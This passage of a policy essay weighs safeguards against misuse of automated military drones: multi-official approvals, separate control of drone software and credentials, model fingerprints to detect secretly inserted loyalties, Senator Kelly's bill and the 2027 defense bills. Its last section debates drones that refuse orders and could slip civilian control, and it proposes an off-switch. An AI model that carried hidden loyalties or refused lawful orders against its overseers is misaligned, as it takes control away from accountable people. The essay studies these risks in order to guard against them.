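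Much depends on who the approvers are. The Secretary and the Chairman are obvious choices, but requiring the Chairman's signature would come close to giving him the military command that section 152 denies him, so Congress would probably have to amend the law. The President can also dismiss both of them and rely on acting replacements. A federal judge is much harder to remove, but would have to be on call day and night and understand a military situation within minutes.

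The President's lawyers would also argue that Congress cannot give anyone a veto over the commander in chief. Congress has clearer authority over which weapons to buy, and it could refuse to pay for any large automated force that acts on one person's order alone.

Requiring more approvals stops more unlawful orders, but it can also hold up lawful ones. Suppose each official has a 90 percent chance of being reachable and approving the lawful order within the hour, and a 30 percent chance of approving the unlawful one. If they decide independently, these invented figures give the following results:

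| Approvals required | Lawful order approved in time | Unlawful order approved |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 30% |
| Both of two | 81% | 9% |
| Any two of three | 97% | 22% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 16% |

Requiring two officials to both approve an order stops most unlawful orders but also blocks about one lawful order in five. Requiring approval from any three of five officials stops more unlawful orders and blocks fewer lawful ones than relying on a single official. That advantage disappears if all five rely on the same legal opinion.

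If the rule covered only large or domestic uses, it would not slow every small operation. But a commander could get around a limit of 500 drones by sending 499 twice. To prevent this, the software would have to count all the drones the commander had moved over a period such as a day.

### Separating supply from use

The services supply forces and combatant commanders use them, and Congress could extend this division to the software of automated forces. A service or a civilian office would control the drones' software, settings and the credentials that determine whose orders they accept. The commander would direct the drones in operations but could not reconfigure them.

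Forethought proposes a similar separation inside AI companies. One team would write a system's rules, another would turn them into training data, and another would train the model, so that nobody acting alone could insert a secret loyalty. Forethought also wants several companies to supply the military's AI, so that one compromised supplier could subvert only part of the force. After training, the developer would compute a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The configuration office could compare the fingerprint of the model in use with the original before each patrol.

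If the general acted alone, this office could cancel his credentials. A President who wanted to unlock the drones' weapons over Washington would need the cooperation of both the office and the general. The President could replace the office's director, but that would take time, and people would notice. The lawful order would not be delayed if the drones already had the software they needed, but if they needed an update to recognize the cargo ship, getting it would probably use up the hour.

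Radio jamming can prevent a drone from receiving notice that a general's credentials have been revoked, and engineers cannot fully solve this problem. If the credentials expire every few hours unless renewed, the drone will eventually stop following his orders, but an enemy could then disable the whole force by jamming it for long enough.

The Pentagon and Congress have instead been moving to combine authority. Hegseth wants to merge procurement with operations. The Senate committee's defense bill would make the head of its proposed robotics command the main authority for operational testing of robotic and autonomous systems, according to PolicyRisk. The commander could also buy limited test and prototype equipment under contracts of up to $20 million each. Control of testing may matter more than the power to make large purchases, which the cap would leave to others.

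### A civilian official with real authority

The assistant secretary who oversees Special Operations Command cannot direct its purchases, learns of some meetings only after they happen, and has too few staff. A civilian overseer of the Autonomous Warfare Command would in effect need to be a service secretary for automated forces, with the power to approve the command's budget and contracts, choose the executive who runs its purchases, and see its test data without asking permission. The commander would still take operational orders from the Secretary of Defense.

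The Senate committee's bill would create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would also serve as the principal cyber advisor, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The advisor's higher rank should strengthen civilian oversight of Cyber Command, but the same person would be the whole department's chief information officer, which could leave little time for overseeing one command.

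A civilian overseer would have no part in the hour-long order unless he controlled the credentials needed to command the drones. His influence would come years earlier, when someone proposed buying drones that a single headquarters could redirect without a second approval.

The easiest way to defeat this reform is to leave the post empty or replace its holder every few months. Congress could give the commander a good reason to want an overseer by making the command's special purchasing powers lapse whenever the post has gone six months without a Senate-confirmed official.

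### Rules in the 2027 defense bills

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in June. The bill would require that a commander or operator be able to understand an autonomous weapon's situation, intervene in or stop its use of force, and keep it within the law. Before troops received a weapon that can choose and attack targets without human supervision, an independent team would have to test it against jamming and false signals, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would then have to certify it. The Pentagon would have to retest the weapon after any significant software update.

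Kelly's bill would also create a central record of incidents, modeled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases in which a machine selected a target its commander did not intend, even if no attack followed. Operators could report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal, and Congress would receive a classified briefing at least twice a year. These measures would restore some of the information Congress loses when machines replace crews.

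O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a provision from Kelly and approved its defense bill by 18 to 9. Kelly voted against the bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency. The Arms Control Association traces most of the rules on autonomy to another bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and says the committee's text also uses substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee's text would write the senior review in Directive 3000.09 into law, so a Secretary could no longer abolish it alone. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

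Kelly's original bill does not require a person to approve each attack. It applies its design rules only "to the maximum extent practicable," and several of them only "when appropriate given system design." O'Shaughnessy and Oyer may therefore go too far when they write that his amendment would keep people involved in attacks and so effectively override President Trump's order to revise the directive.

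Kelly's rules would do little to stop the order to Washington. His bill defines the use of force as kinetic force against a target, which does not cover flying the drones there. It requires that a commander or an operator be able to intervene, but the commander may be the one misusing the drones. An incident report would not help much either, because most of the listed incidents are failures or unintended actions, and these drones would be doing what their commander intended. A rival bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would at least set safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well, which would cover these drones if a person chose their targets.

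The House Armed Services Committee approved its own defense bill on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) saw both chambers' bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. She found the House friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid. The Senate version would restrict some officials' travel until they met certain objectives.

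The Senate withdrew a motion to take up its committee's bill on July 23 (BillTrack50, 2026). In October, the Center for American Progress urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to put strong safeguards in the final bill. The House committee released a final version on December 8, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day, but the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a government funding measure. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives has sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and on the test director's deputies. The Senate committee's rules on human judgment will bind the Pentagon only if the version both chambers pass includes them.

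### The hour-long order under each design

Nobody seems to have published timings for approvals of this kind, so the delays in the table are rough judgments.

| Design | A general orders the drones to Washington alone | The President orders it through a willing general | Delay to the lawful order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines check the sender's authority | Stops him | No effect | Seconds |
| Machines judge whether the order is lawful | Probably stops him | Stops it only if the illegality is obvious to the machines | Seconds, unless they refuse by mistake |
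| Weapons lock over American soil | Drones can fly there but not fire | The same, until someone removes the lock | None at sea |
| Several officials must approve | Stops him | Stops it if enough of them refuse and he cannot replace them in time | Minutes, or the whole hour if officials are out of reach |
| Another office controls configuration | Stops him if it cancels his credentials in time | The office can refuse to unlock the weapons | None, unless the mission needs new software |
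| Civilian overseer | Little effect that day | Little effect that day | None |
| Rules in Kelly's bill | Little effect that day | Little effect that day | None, though testing may delay the drones' entry into service |

Most of the designs that take effect within an hour would stop the general, but only a few would have much chance of stopping the President. The most promising combination is a lock on the drones' weapons inside the United States, a separate office that controls the lock, and several officials who must agree before that office may open it. The President would have to win over or replace people in more than one office, which would give officials time to warn Congress or resign in public.

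The same delay would be much more dangerous in a war abroad, where a fleet could lose ships while officials sought a second approval. It makes sense, then, to require several approvals for armed uses at home and fewer, or none, for operations against a foreign enemy. The cargo ship off Virginia falls between these two cases. Congress could let the drones attack it at sea on the usual orders and require the extra approvals only over land, with an exception for incoming weapons.

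### What divided authority cost before 1986

The reformers of 1986 would have had good reason to distrust some of these proposals. Divided authority had contributed to the confusion at Desert One, and each service could delay joint decisions for its own reasons. A rule about who may start a domestic use of force is less damaging than either problem, provided that one commander directs the force once the operation begins.

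Other parts of the proposals could bring the old failures back. If an office changed the drones' software without telling the commander, he would be in much the same position as the commander responsible for Beirut, who did not know which units he had. Drones from different suppliers might be unable to exchange data, as the services' radios could not communicate in Grenada. Congress could require notice of every software change and a common communications standard. But a flaw in that standard could affect every supplier's drones, which is the danger that using several suppliers was meant to reduce.

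People can also use a veto for their own ends. A Chairman whose signature the President needed could ask for something in return, and a partisan official could block a lawful deployment meant to protect a courthouse from a mob. Conversely, a President could fill every approving post with people who never refuse. Congress could make abuse of the veto riskier by requiring written reasons within a day of any refusal. It could reduce the danger of compliant appointees by including at least one approver whom the President cannot dismiss.

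### Whether machines that refuse would escape civilian control

A machine that can refuse orders might become a center of power that no civilian controls. Drones that run the same software would all refuse together, so a commander could lose the use of his whole force during a battle. A company's model spec could also limit what an elected President can order. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic already raised the question of whether a company can set such limits by contract, and building them into the weapons would make it more serious.

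Proponents reply that a power to refuse is much smaller than a power to command. If drones refuse to fly to the Capitol, Congress can still meet and the President remains in office. Congress could also write, publish and amend the list of forbidden orders, so that a refusal would carry out a decision elected civilians had made in advance. Soldiers must already refuse patently illegal orders, so civilian control has never meant that one civilian can have any order obeyed. Forethought adds that people should have a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment, so that they could shut down machines that had gone wrong and use human troops instead.

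This reply works well for a short list of domestic prohibitions, but much less well for machines that judge the legality of every order in a war, where doing nothing can also get people killed. If the drones wrongly refused to stop the cargo ship, an off-switch would not protect the naval base. The President would need either a way to overrule the drones, which he could also misuse, or enough crewed ships and aircraft nearby to stop the ship without them.
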